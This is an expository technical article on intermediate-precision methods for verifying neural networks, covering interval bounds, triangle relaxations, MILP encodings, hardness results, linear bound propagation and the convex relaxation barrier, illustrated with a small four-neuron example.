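# Intermediate-precision methods for neural network verification

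## The verification question and the two ends of the precision range

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region. Running the network on examples cannot prove this, because even a tiny region around one photograph holds more inputs than anyone could try. A network that classifies the photograph correctly may still misclassify a copy that looks the same to a person (an adversarial example). Image classifiers are the usual test cases, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

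A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. The fastest verifiers over-estimate the range of a network's outputs, so they often fail to prove true properties. Exact verifiers represent the network without error and could in principle settle every question, but they may run out of time, sometimes on networks with only a few hundred neurons. Intermediate-precision methods fall between the two, giving up some of the speed of the fastest verifiers for more precision.

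### Queries and their answers

A *query* consists of a network, a region of inputs, and a property that must hold for every input in the region. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put all queries into one form. They add layers to the end of the network so that it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds, and then look for the minimum of this output over the region. If the minimum is positive, the property is proved, and the minimum is the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Proving that an output stays below some threshold is the same task with a maximum in place of the minimum.

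The standard example is *local robustness*, the property that every input within a small distance (the *radius*) of a given input gets the same predicted class. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the region is a box, with one interval per pixel. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, therefore write the property as a set of comparisons in which the score of the class predicted for the given input must exceed every other score everywhere in the box. With ten classes, there are nine score differences, and each needs a positive lower bound.

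A verifier may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or do neither within its time limit, which leaves the query *undecided*. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven, and *complete* if it settles every query given unlimited time. A program that reports "undecided" for every query is sound, so the difficulty is in settling many queries while staying sound.

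### Interval bounds and a network with four neurons

Each neuron in a layered network forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes $\max(0,x)$. If a network contained only weighted sums, a query would reduce to a linear program, the optimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the reduction. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Verification is therefore hard because of the ReLUs, though only some of them contribute to the difficulty.

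Suppose the input $x$ of a ReLU stays between $l$ and $u$ throughout the region. If $u \le 0$, the output is always 0. If $l \ge 0$, the output always equals $x$. In both cases the neuron is linear over the region, and a verifier can treat it exactly without extra computation. If $l < 0 < u$, the input can be negative or positive, and the neuron is called *unstable*.

The simplest way to find $l$ and $u$ is interval arithmetic. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. At a ReLU, any negative endpoint of the interval becomes 0. One pass through the layers bounds every neuron and the output, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

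A small network shows what goes wrong. It has three inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$, each anywhere in $[-1,1]$, and four hidden neurons:

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad a_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3),\quad a_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3).$$

Its output is $f=a_1+a_2+a_3-a_4$. (The first two neurons also open the running example in *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang's 2023 survey of certification methods.) The inputs of $a_1$ and $a_2$ range over $[-2,2]$ and those of $a_3$ and $a_4$ over $[-1,1]$, so all four neurons are unstable. After the ReLUs, $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in $[0,2]$, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ in $[0,1]$. The interval upper bound on the output is $2+2+1-0=5$.

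The true maximum is 2. Since $a_3$ and $a_4$ have the same input, they are always equal and cancel. For the other two there are three cases:

- If both are on, their sum is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If one is on, the sum is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, again at most 2.
- If both are off, the sum is 0.

The value 2 does occur, for example at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$.

All four hidden ranges were exact. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The error enters at the next step, which adds extreme values that no single input can produce together. Here, $a_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, but $a_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is $-1$. This conflict accounts for 2 of the 3 units by which the interval bound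 overshoots, and ignoring that $a_3$ equals $a_4$ accounts for the other. In a deep network, interval arithmetic loses dependencies like these between neurons at every layer, and each layer's inflated ranges feed into the next.

The properties $f<3.2$, $f<2.7$ and $f<2.2$ are all true of this network, and each is harder to prove than the one before. Interval bounds prove none of them, and an exact verifier proves all three. Which ones an intermediate method proves depends on which of the two dependencies it recovers and how much of each.

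### The triangle relaxation

A *relaxation* is a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. If $f$ stays below 3.2 over this larger set of behaviours, it also stays below 3.2 for the network, because the set includes everything the network can do. If $f$ reaches 3.2 somewhere in the larger set, the result is inconclusive, because that point may be one that no real input produces. A computed bound is *tighter* (or more precise) the closer it is to the true extreme value.

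For a single unstable ReLU with input $x \in [l,u]$ and output $y$, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from $(l,0)$ to the origin and then up to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex region around it has these three points as corners, and three inequalities describe it:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

The first two are the lower faces, and together they require $y$ to be at least $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The third is the upper face, the straight line between the two ends of the graph. For $a_1$, with $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the upper face is $y \le (x+2)/2$. The gap is widest at $x=0$, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to 1. In general the widest gap is $-ul/(u-l)$. It shrinks to 0 as either $l$ or $u$ approaches 0, so tighter bounds on a neuron's input give a thinner triangle.

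If a verifier replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle, all constraints are linear and a linear program gives a bound on the output. Each triangle is the tightest convex region for its own neuron, but it contains no information about other neurons except what passes through the weighted sums.

### The exact encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must take whole values. One such variable per unstable neuron is enough to represent a ReLU network without error. Tjeng and colleagues use a variable $a$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, with the constraints

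$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $a=0$, the third constraint becomes $y\le 0$, which together with $y\ge 0$ forces $y=0$. The second then requires $x\le 0$, and the fourth, $y\le x-l$, holds because $x\ge l$. When $a=1$, the fourth constraint becomes $y\le x$, which together with $y\ge x$ forces $y=x$, and the third becomes $y\le u$, which already holds. The five constraints therefore admit exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

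This encoding and the triangle are closer relatives than they look. Allow $a$ to take any value in $[0,1]$ and fix some $x$. The largest possible $y$ is then the smaller of $ua$ and $x-l(1-a)$. The first of these rises as $a$ grows and the second falls (recall that $l$ is negative), so the best choice of $a$ is where they cross:

$$ua = x-l(1-a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{x-l}{u-l}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\le\frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

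That is the upper face of the triangle, and the constraints already included the two lower faces. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call the equivalence folklore and prove it along these lines. The equivalence means that the linear program over triangles and the exact MILP differ only in whether certain variables must be integers. A verifier can make that choice separately for each neuron.

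The equivalence also explains why $l$ and $u$ affect how fast exact solvers run. A MILP solver searches over values of the whole-number variables, and at each step it solves a relaxed problem to identify parts of the search it can skip. It can skip less when the triangles are wide. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by replacing the two bounds of every neuron with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. The encoding stayed exact, but the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

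### Why exact verification is NP-complete

With $n$ unstable ReLUs there are $2^n$ on/off patterns, and in the worst case a straightforward search has to visit all of them. Cleverer methods probably can't avoid this kind of growth altogether, because deciding whether a query has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. Most researchers expect that no such method exists.

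Katz and colleagues gave the first version of the proof. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them. They use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate instead of the counterexample itself, because the counterexample's coordinates are real numbers and the original proof did not show that they can be written down briefly. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU becomes a linear equation and one inequality, and a linear program finishes the check. In the four-neuron network, for instance, the pattern "all on" leaves $f=2x_1$ to maximise. A corollary that matters for all methods between the two ends of the precision range is that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, because there is then only a constant number of patterns to try.

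For the hardness half, Katz and colleagues built networks out of logical formulas. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a much shorter argument. Take any graph, assign an input $x_i\in[0,1]$ to each node, and let the network compute

$$\sum_{\text{edges } ij}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}|x_i-x_j|.$$

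This sum is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so moving an input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger sum, never lowers it. Doing this for every input in turn shows that the sum reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1. Such a point splits the nodes into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. Maximising the output therefore solves the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

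For three nodes, each joined to the other two, the network has six ReLUs. Its true maximum is 2, because any split of the nodes into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group. The interval bound is 6, and the triangle relaxation gives 3. A short calculation shows that the relaxation returns the number of edges on any graph, so it doesn't help find the best cut.

It is easier to certify that a property fails than that it holds, because a counterexample is short. Proving that no counterexample exists is a problem in coNP, where short proofs are not expected in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

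Restricting the network in other ways does not help much either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network's output reaches zero remains NP-complete even with a single input in $[0,1]$ and layers of at most four neurons. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that listing every region on which the network is linear is essentially the fastest possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ neurons, this method takes time on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, which is polynomial only if both depth and input dimension are fixed. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the exponent is at least 784.

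Under a standard assumption, bad cases remain even when the weights are not perfectly aligned. Soltanalian added independent random noise to every weight and showed that no sound and complete verifier then has polynomial expected running time on every network an adversary might start from.

### What this implies for a particular query

These theorems all concern the worst case over whole families of queries, so they limit verification in practice less than one might fear. Soltanalian explicitly declines to claim that typical trained networks are hard. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so a search over all activation patterns would have up to $2^{300}$ cases, yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks because many ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search.

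A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its queries are. Tjeng and colleagues compared five digit classifiers at the same radius (0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and averaged the results over the test images. Networks labelled LP or SDP were trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case error, obtained from a linear or a semidefinite program respectively. Those labelled "adversarial" were trained on adversarial examples.

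| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, LP | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, LP | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, SDP | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and differ only in training. The number of unstable neurons predicts the time far better than the total number does, but the last network has fewer unstable neurons than the first and takes almost seven times as long. This is partly because quickly computed bounds ruled out about seven of the other classes for the first network before the search began, but none for the last. Bunel and colleagues add that the radius matters, so one network can produce both easy and hard queries.

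Newer verifiers have not removed this pattern. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on branch-and-bound (splitting a query into subproblems and bounding each), on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs in five layers. It proved 33% of images robust within 10 seconds per image and 40% within 2,000 seconds. Attacks had found counterexamples for only a few images, and half of all images remained undecided. The same verifier decided every image on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, taking 2 seconds on average. That network was trained to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29% of images correctly.

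A *verification-agnostic* network is one that was trained without any measure to make it easier to verify. Liao and colleagues argue that verifiers must handle such networks, because whoever wants the proof often has no access to the training data or no control over the training.

### What "intermediate" can mean

One way to reach intermediate precision is to tighten the relaxations. The triangle is already the tightest convex region for a single ReLU, so any improvement has to come from tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ or from constraints that involve more than one neuron, such as one that relates $a_1$ to $a_2$ in the example. Some fast verifiers instead start with a looser relaxation than the triangle, keeping a single lower line per neuron and optimising its slope.

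Another way is to treat a few neurons exactly and relax the rest. Partial MILP does this by keeping the integer constraints on only some of the variables in the MILP encoding. In the example, one might treat $a_3$ exactly and use the triangle relaxation for the other three neurons.

Another option is to stop a complete search early. An unfinished branch-and-bound search has a valid bound for each open subproblem, and the weakest of these bounds is valid for the whole query.

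The line between complete and incomplete methods isn't sharp. A partial MILP becomes exact once its selected neurons include all the unstable ones. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, in that it settles a fraction of the queries and a longer limit raises that fraction. On the SDP-trained network with 500 neurons, their own verifier, with 1,200 seconds per image, could establish only that between 14% and 31% of test images were either misclassified or open to attack. An incomplete verifier had found proofs for 372 of the images on which theirs ran out of time, but the incomplete verifier had an advantage because the network had been trained to optimise the bound it computes.

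## Attacks, fast linear bounds and the limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Verifiers usually start with a fast attack, which searches for a counterexample, and then try to prove the property with a fast bounding method. The attack comes first because no bounding method can prove a property that is false. Only queries that are neither refuted nor proven at this stage need a slower method.

### Searching for a counterexample

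The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the input region and computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, just as training computes gradients with respect to the weights. It then takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property. If the step leaves the region, PGD projects the point back to the nearest point inside. It takes a few dozen such steps, computing a new gradient for each.

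In the four-neuron example, $f=a_1+a_2+a_3-a_4$ and every input lies in $[-1,1]$, so an attack searches for an input that makes $f$ large. If it starts at $x=(0.3,\,0.1,\,0.5)$, all four neurons are on, so $f=2x_1$ near this point and the gradient is $(2,0,0)$. The attack raises $x_1$ to its upper limit of 1, where $f=2$. This is the true maximum, so the attack would refute a claim such as $f<1.9$. If it starts at $(-0.5,\,0.1,\,0.5)$ instead, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are off, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ cancel. The gradient is then zero and the attack never moves. Restarting from other random points solves this problem, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a property, however many restarts are used.

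PGD finds most of the counterexamples that exist, at least on small networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, compared it with an exact solver on a digit classifier for which the solver could settle every image. The network misclassified 4.09% of test images without an attack. At radius 0.1, PGD raised the error to 13.39%, and the exact worst-case error was 14.45%. PGD therefore found a counterexample for about nine in ten of the correctly classified images that had one.

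### Linear bounds from the output back to the input

Interval arithmetic loses precision because it takes the extreme value of each neuron separately. Linear bound propagation puts this step off until the end. It carries linear expressions through the network instead of numbers, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the standard methods of this kind, and both work backwards from the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, describe the procedure, which for an upper bound goes as follows:

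1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of these outputs by a line in the neuron's own input. A neuron with a positive weight gets a line that lies above its ReLU, and a neuron with a negative weight gets one that lies below.
3. Substitute the weighted sum that forms each neuron's input, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain.
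5. Take the maximum of the resulting linear function over the input region.

If the region is a box with centre $x^0$ and radius $\epsilon$, and the linear function is $A\cdot x+d$, the maximum in step 5 is $A\cdot x^0+\epsilon\sum_i|A_i|+d$.

For an unstable neuron with input $z\in[l,u]$, the two lines are

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper line is the upper face of the triangle. The triangle has two lower faces, but the substitution can only handle one lower line per neuron, so the method has to choose a line. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the two faces. Any slope $\alpha$ in between is also valid, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative. Stable neurons are already linear and need no approximation.

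In the four-neuron example, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have positive weights and $a_4$ has a negative one:

$$a_1\le\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2},\quad a_2\le\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2},\quad a_3\le\frac{x_3+1}{2},\quad a_4\ge\alpha x_3.$$

Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives

$$f\;\le\;x_1+2.5+\left(\tfrac12-\alpha\right)x_3\;\le\;3.5+\left|\tfrac12-\alpha\right|.$$

The terms in $x_2$ cancel, so we no longer compute the bound as if $x_2$ were 1 and $-1$ at the same time. With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ the bound is 4, which is better than the interval bound of 5. With $\alpha=\frac12$ it is 3.5.

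The example has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic gives exact values of $l$ and $u$. In a deeper network, the verifier first has to bound the input of every hidden neuron, which it does by treating that neuron as the output of a smaller network and running the same procedure. Salman and colleagues point out that the total computation therefore grows with the square of the depth. The method never calls an LP solver, though, and each pass is about as simple as the gradient computation in training.

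### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly set each lower slope by a quick rule that keeps the line close to the ReLU. The area between the two over $[l,u]$ is

$$\frac{\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2}{2}.$$

This is linear in $\alpha$, so the area is smallest at an end of the range. The best slope by this measure is 1 if $u>-l$ and 0 if $u<-l$. Older methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ instead make the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope $u/(u-l)$. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly give better verification results.

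For $a_4$, though, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the area is $\frac12$ whatever the slope. An area rule therefore can't distinguish a slope of $\frac12$ from 0 or 1, although $\frac12$ gives a better bound. The parallel-line rule happens to pick $\frac12$ here and gets 3.5, which beats the area rule, even though the area rule usually does better. No rule that considers each neuron in isolation can always pick the best slope, because the best slope depends on how the neuron's error combines with the others later in the network. In this case, the error in $a_4$ has to line up with the error in $a_3$.

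Xu and colleagues therefore treat the slopes as variables and optimise them, a method now called α-CROWN. They start from slopes chosen by a quick rule, compute the gradient of the final bound with respect to every slope, take a step that tightens the bound, and clip each slope to $[0,1]$. In the example, starting at $\alpha=0$ gives a bound of 4, and gradient steps move $\alpha$ towards $\frac12$. Every slope in $[0,1]$ gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. The computation also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), and Xu and colleagues report that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

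Xu and colleagues show that, with $l$ and $u$ fixed, the best possible slopes give exactly the bound that a linear program (LP) over the triangles would give. In the four-neuron example, better slopes therefore cannot lower the bound below 3.5. For the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=x_3=0$, the network's real values of $a_1$ to $a_4$ are 1, 1, 0 and 0. But the values $a_1=a_2=1.5$, $a_3=0.5$ and $a_4=0$ also lie inside their triangles, and they give $f=3.5$. So no method that uses only these triangles can prove $f<3.2$.

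### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that a family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, has a limit of this kind. These verifiers compute bounds $l$ and $u$ for each neuron's input, replace each activation function with a convex region over $[l, u]$, and optimise over all the values the regions allow. The triangle is the tightest such region for a ReLU, so none of these verifiers can give tighter bounds than the LP over the triangles, provided that this LP uses the tightest bounds on hidden neurons that the family can produce.

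Duality does not get around this limit. Every minimisation problem has a dual, a second problem in which any candidate solution gives a valid lower bound on the first (for a maximisation problem, an upper bound). The dual of the LP cannot give a tighter bound than the LP itself. Earlier work had also taken the dual of the exact problem, without relaxing the ReLUs, but Salman and colleagues proved that this dual gives the same value as the triangle relaxation. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

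The theorem might not matter in practice if the limit were close to the true value, so they measured the gap. The hidden bounds also have to be as tight as possible, so they solved two linear programs (LPs) for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then the LP for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the result with a quick propagation method (essentially the fixed-slope method described above), with PGD, and with the exact MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues at one hour per image.

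They reported lower and upper bounds on the share of test images that an attacker could get the network to misclassify. The difference between the bounds is the share left undecided. The table shows this difference for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The attack column includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

| Training | Radius | Refuted by attack | Undecided, quick propagation | Undecided, LP for every neuron | Undecided, MILP for one hour |
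|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 18.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 55.5% | 45.3% | 28.2% |
| To optimise an LP bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0% |

In the second row, the linear programs settled about ten percentage points more of the images than the quick method did. The exact solver proved robustness for at least another 27% of the test images, and no method under the barrier can prove it for those images.

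Salman and colleagues also used ten images per dataset to compare the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample with the largest radius the relaxations could certify. The first was 1.5 to 5 times the second on digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times the second on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the MILP solver, because the true radius lies somewhere between the two and some of the gap may come from PGD missing counterexamples at smaller radii.

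The last row of the table shows that the barrier affects some networks much more than others. If training has pushed a network towards weights for which the LP bound is tight, a better method can prove little more. The barrier matters most for verification-agnostic networks. These results are from 2019 and the networks are small. Faster hardware has since made the LP quicker to solve, but it doesn't change the bound.

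### What the barrier assumes

The barrier depends on four assumptions: the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, relates a neuron's output only to the single number that enters its ReLU, bounds a hidden neuron using only the layers before it, and never splits a neuron into its on and off cases. Later methods avoid the barrier by dropping one of these assumptions.

Constraints that join several neurons drop the first assumption, and branch-and-bound and partial MILP drop the last. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the barrier as its reason for using multi-neuron constraints, so the 2019 result is still relevant.

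The second assumption is easy to overlook. The triangle is the tightest convex region for $a_1$ as a function of $x_1+x_2$, but a verifier can also look at $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. Since $x_2\le1$, the neuron's output is at most $1+x_1$ when it is on. When it is off, its output is 0, which is also at most $1+x_1$. The same argument with the inputs swapped gives a second inequality, and $a_2$ has a matching pair:

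$$a_1\le 1+x_1,\quad a_1\le 1+x_2,\qquad a_2\le 1+x_1,\quad a_2\le 1-x_2.$$

Adding the second and fourth inequalities gives $a_1+a_2\le2$, which is exact, whereas the triangles gave only 3. The error in $a_3-a_4$ remains because those neurons have a single input each, and the triangle is already the best region for them. The total bound is 2.5, which proves $f<3.2$ and $f<2.7$ but not $f<2.2$.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea for neurons with any number of inputs. Each inequality involves only one ReLU and its inputs, so the method passes the barrier without joint constraints on neurons in the same layer. Its fast propagation-based algorithm verified more than the strongest possible method under the barrier could on the same networks. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues,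 2021) lists relaxations of this type among those that may need exponentially many constraints, so a verifier has to choose which ones to add.

### Tighter bounds on hidden layers

A verifier that uses only triangles can still make them thinner by tightening the bounds on each neuron's input. The gains compound in deep networks because each layer's bounds depend on the triangles in earlier layers.

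The difficulty is the number of bounds. Every hidden neuron needs two. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues used has 6,244 neurons, so it needs about 12,500 bounds before the verifier reaches the output. They describe the usual compromise, which is to compute hidden bounds by fast propagation and use the slower relaxation only for the output.

This compromise explains why α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than an LP solver, as Xu and colleagues observed. When the hidden bounds $l$ and $u$ are fixed, the best slopes can only match the LP, and gradient steps may not find them. But α-CROWN also computes $l$ and $u$ by propagation, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. When the optimiser changes those slopes, it tightens the hidden bounds and the output bound at the same time. An LP solver can't do this, because the problem is no longer linear once $l$ and $u$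 are variables.

In one example that they plot, the LP bound is much tighter than the bound from unoptimised slopes, but optimising the slopes soon gives a tighter bound than the LP. When they rebuilt the LP with the optimised hidden bounds, it was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN, so optimising the slopes had already achieved nearly all the tightening that an LP could provide.

None of this breaks the barrier. α-CROWN beats an LP whose hidden bounds come from quick propagation, but it can't beat one whose hidden bounds are themselves solutions of linear programs, which Salman and colleagues used 22 CPU-years to compute. α-CROWN gets close to that limit with little enough computation to be practical in a verifier.

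### Assuming that the property fails

A verifier can prove that there is no counterexample by assuming that there is one and working out what properties it must have. This assumption adds a constraint on the output, which can tighten every bound in the network. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) added this constraint to bound propagation in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, and called the method INVPROP.

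In the four-neuron example, a counterexample to the property $f<3.2$ would have $f\ge3.2$. Linear propagation with $\alpha=\frac12$ gave $f\le x_1+2.5$, so a counterexample needs $x_1\ge0.7$. With $\alpha=0$ the bound was $x_1+2.5+\frac12x_3$. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, a counterexample also needs $x_3\ge-0.6$. In the same way, $\alpha=1$ gives $x_3\le0.6$.

These new ranges make the triangles thinner. The inputs of $a_1$ and $a_2$ now lie in $[-0.3,\,2]$ instead of $[-2,2]$, and the upper faces give

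$$a_1+a_2\;\le\;\frac{2(2x_1+0.6)}{2.3}\;\le\;2.27.$$

The inputs of $a_3$ and $a_4$ lie in $[-0.6,\,0.6]$, so $a_3-a_4\le0.3$. A counterexample would therefore have $f\le2.57$, but it must also have $f\ge3.2$, so none exists and the property holds. The verifier proved this with triangles alone. The barrier rules out such a proof when hidden bounds depend only on earlier layers, but the verifier dropped that assumption.

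The bound of 2.57 applies only to inputs with $f\ge3.2$, and there are none, so it isn't a bound on the network. For a different threshold, the verifier has to start again. It needs two rounds to prove $f<2.7$. The first gives $x_1\ge0.2$, and the second uses the thinner triangles to get $x_1\ge0.74$ and $|x_3|\le0.75$. With those ranges, $f$ can be at most about 2.61, which contradicts the assumption that $f\ge2.7$. For $f<2.2$, the bounds stop improving at about $x_1\ge0.65$, and the query stays undecided.

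In a large network, nobody would want to solve a linear program for each of these steps. Kotha and colleagues use a dual variable $\gamma\ge0$ instead, which acts as a price for violating the output constraint. To find a lower bound on $x_1$, the method minimises $x_1+\gamma(3.2-f)$ over the whole box. For a true counterexample the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum can't exceed the counterexample's value of $x_1$. With $\gamma=0$ the result is the old bound, $-1$. With $\gamma=1$ it is

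$$x_1+3.2-f\;\ge\;x_1+3.2-(x_1+2.5)\;=\;0.7.$$

INVPROP uses gradient ascent to find good values of $\gamma$ and good slopes together, whereas α-CROWN optimises only the slopes. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0, INVPROP reduces to α-CROWN.

The extra precision takes more computation. Ordinary propagation can finish one layer and move on to the next, but with an output constraint, a better bound anywhere can improve bounds everywhere, so the method goes over the whole network repeatedly. Kotha and colleagues describe the computation needed to refine every layer as quadratic in the depth, compared with linear for ordinary propagation. Salman and colleagues already call ordinary propagation quadratic, because they count every layer that each backward pass crosses. One way to reduce the computation is to apply the constraint only to the last few hidden layers, where it has the most direct effect.

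An earlier method, DeepSRGR, used the same output constraint as INVPROP but needed an LP solver. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, which combines propagation with branch-and-bound. They ran the combined verifier on four digit classifiers, with 50 images each and a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the number of images proved robust, with the mean time in brackets.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
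|---|---|---|---|
| FFN4 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| FFN5 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| FFN6 | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| FFN7 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

INVPROP raised the total modestly, from 149 to 154 out of 200, and also saved time on three of the four networks. The DeepSRGR times come from its own 2021 paper and were measured on different hardware, so only their order of magnitude is informative, but hardware alone doesn't explain a thousandfold difference. On the third network, DeepSRGR proved one more image than INVPROP but took 6,000 times as long.

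The method also worked on an object detector with 167,000 neurons from the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Both versions proved 348 of its 464 queries within four seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the other 116 within five minutes, and with INVPROP it proved six more. In this test, Kotha and colleagues applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers.

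The gains are far larger when the input region is wide and the output constraint is restrictive. Kotha and colleagues tested this on a simple control system by asking which starting states lead to a collision ten steps later. The starting state could be almost anything, so ordinary bounds on the hidden neurons were nearly useless. An earlier LP-based method returned a region about 4,000 times larger than the true one, while INVPROP returned one 1.46 times larger in less than half the time. In a robustness query, the box around the image is already small, which probably explains why assuming a counterexample exists helps less there.

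### Faster solvers for the same linear program

A verifier can try to solve the LP over the triangles faster instead of looking for tighter bounds than it gives. General LP solvers are slow on it, partly because they don't use the network's structure. For example, they treat a convolution as an arbitrary linear map. They also run on CPUs rather than GPUs.

Dual solvers are the main alternative. They remove some constraints from the problem and penalize violations in the objective instead, as INVPROP does with the output constraint. The remaining problem is easy to solve, and any choice of penalty weights gives a valid bound. The solver then adjusts the weights to tighten it. Since every intermediate result is sound, the user can decide how long to spend on each bound.

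De Palma and colleagues use a version called Lagrangian decomposition. It splits the problem into pieces, gives each piece its own copy of the variables it shares with its neighbours, and adds a penalty, weighted by multipliers, when two copies disagree. Each piece is then small enough to solve directly. They proved that for any multipliers an older dual method reaches, the corresponding bound from the decomposition is at least as tight. Both methods converge to the LP value, but the decomposition searches a smaller set of multipliers that always contains the best ones. The operations resemble ordinary passes through the network, so one GPU can solve several hundred of these problems at once.

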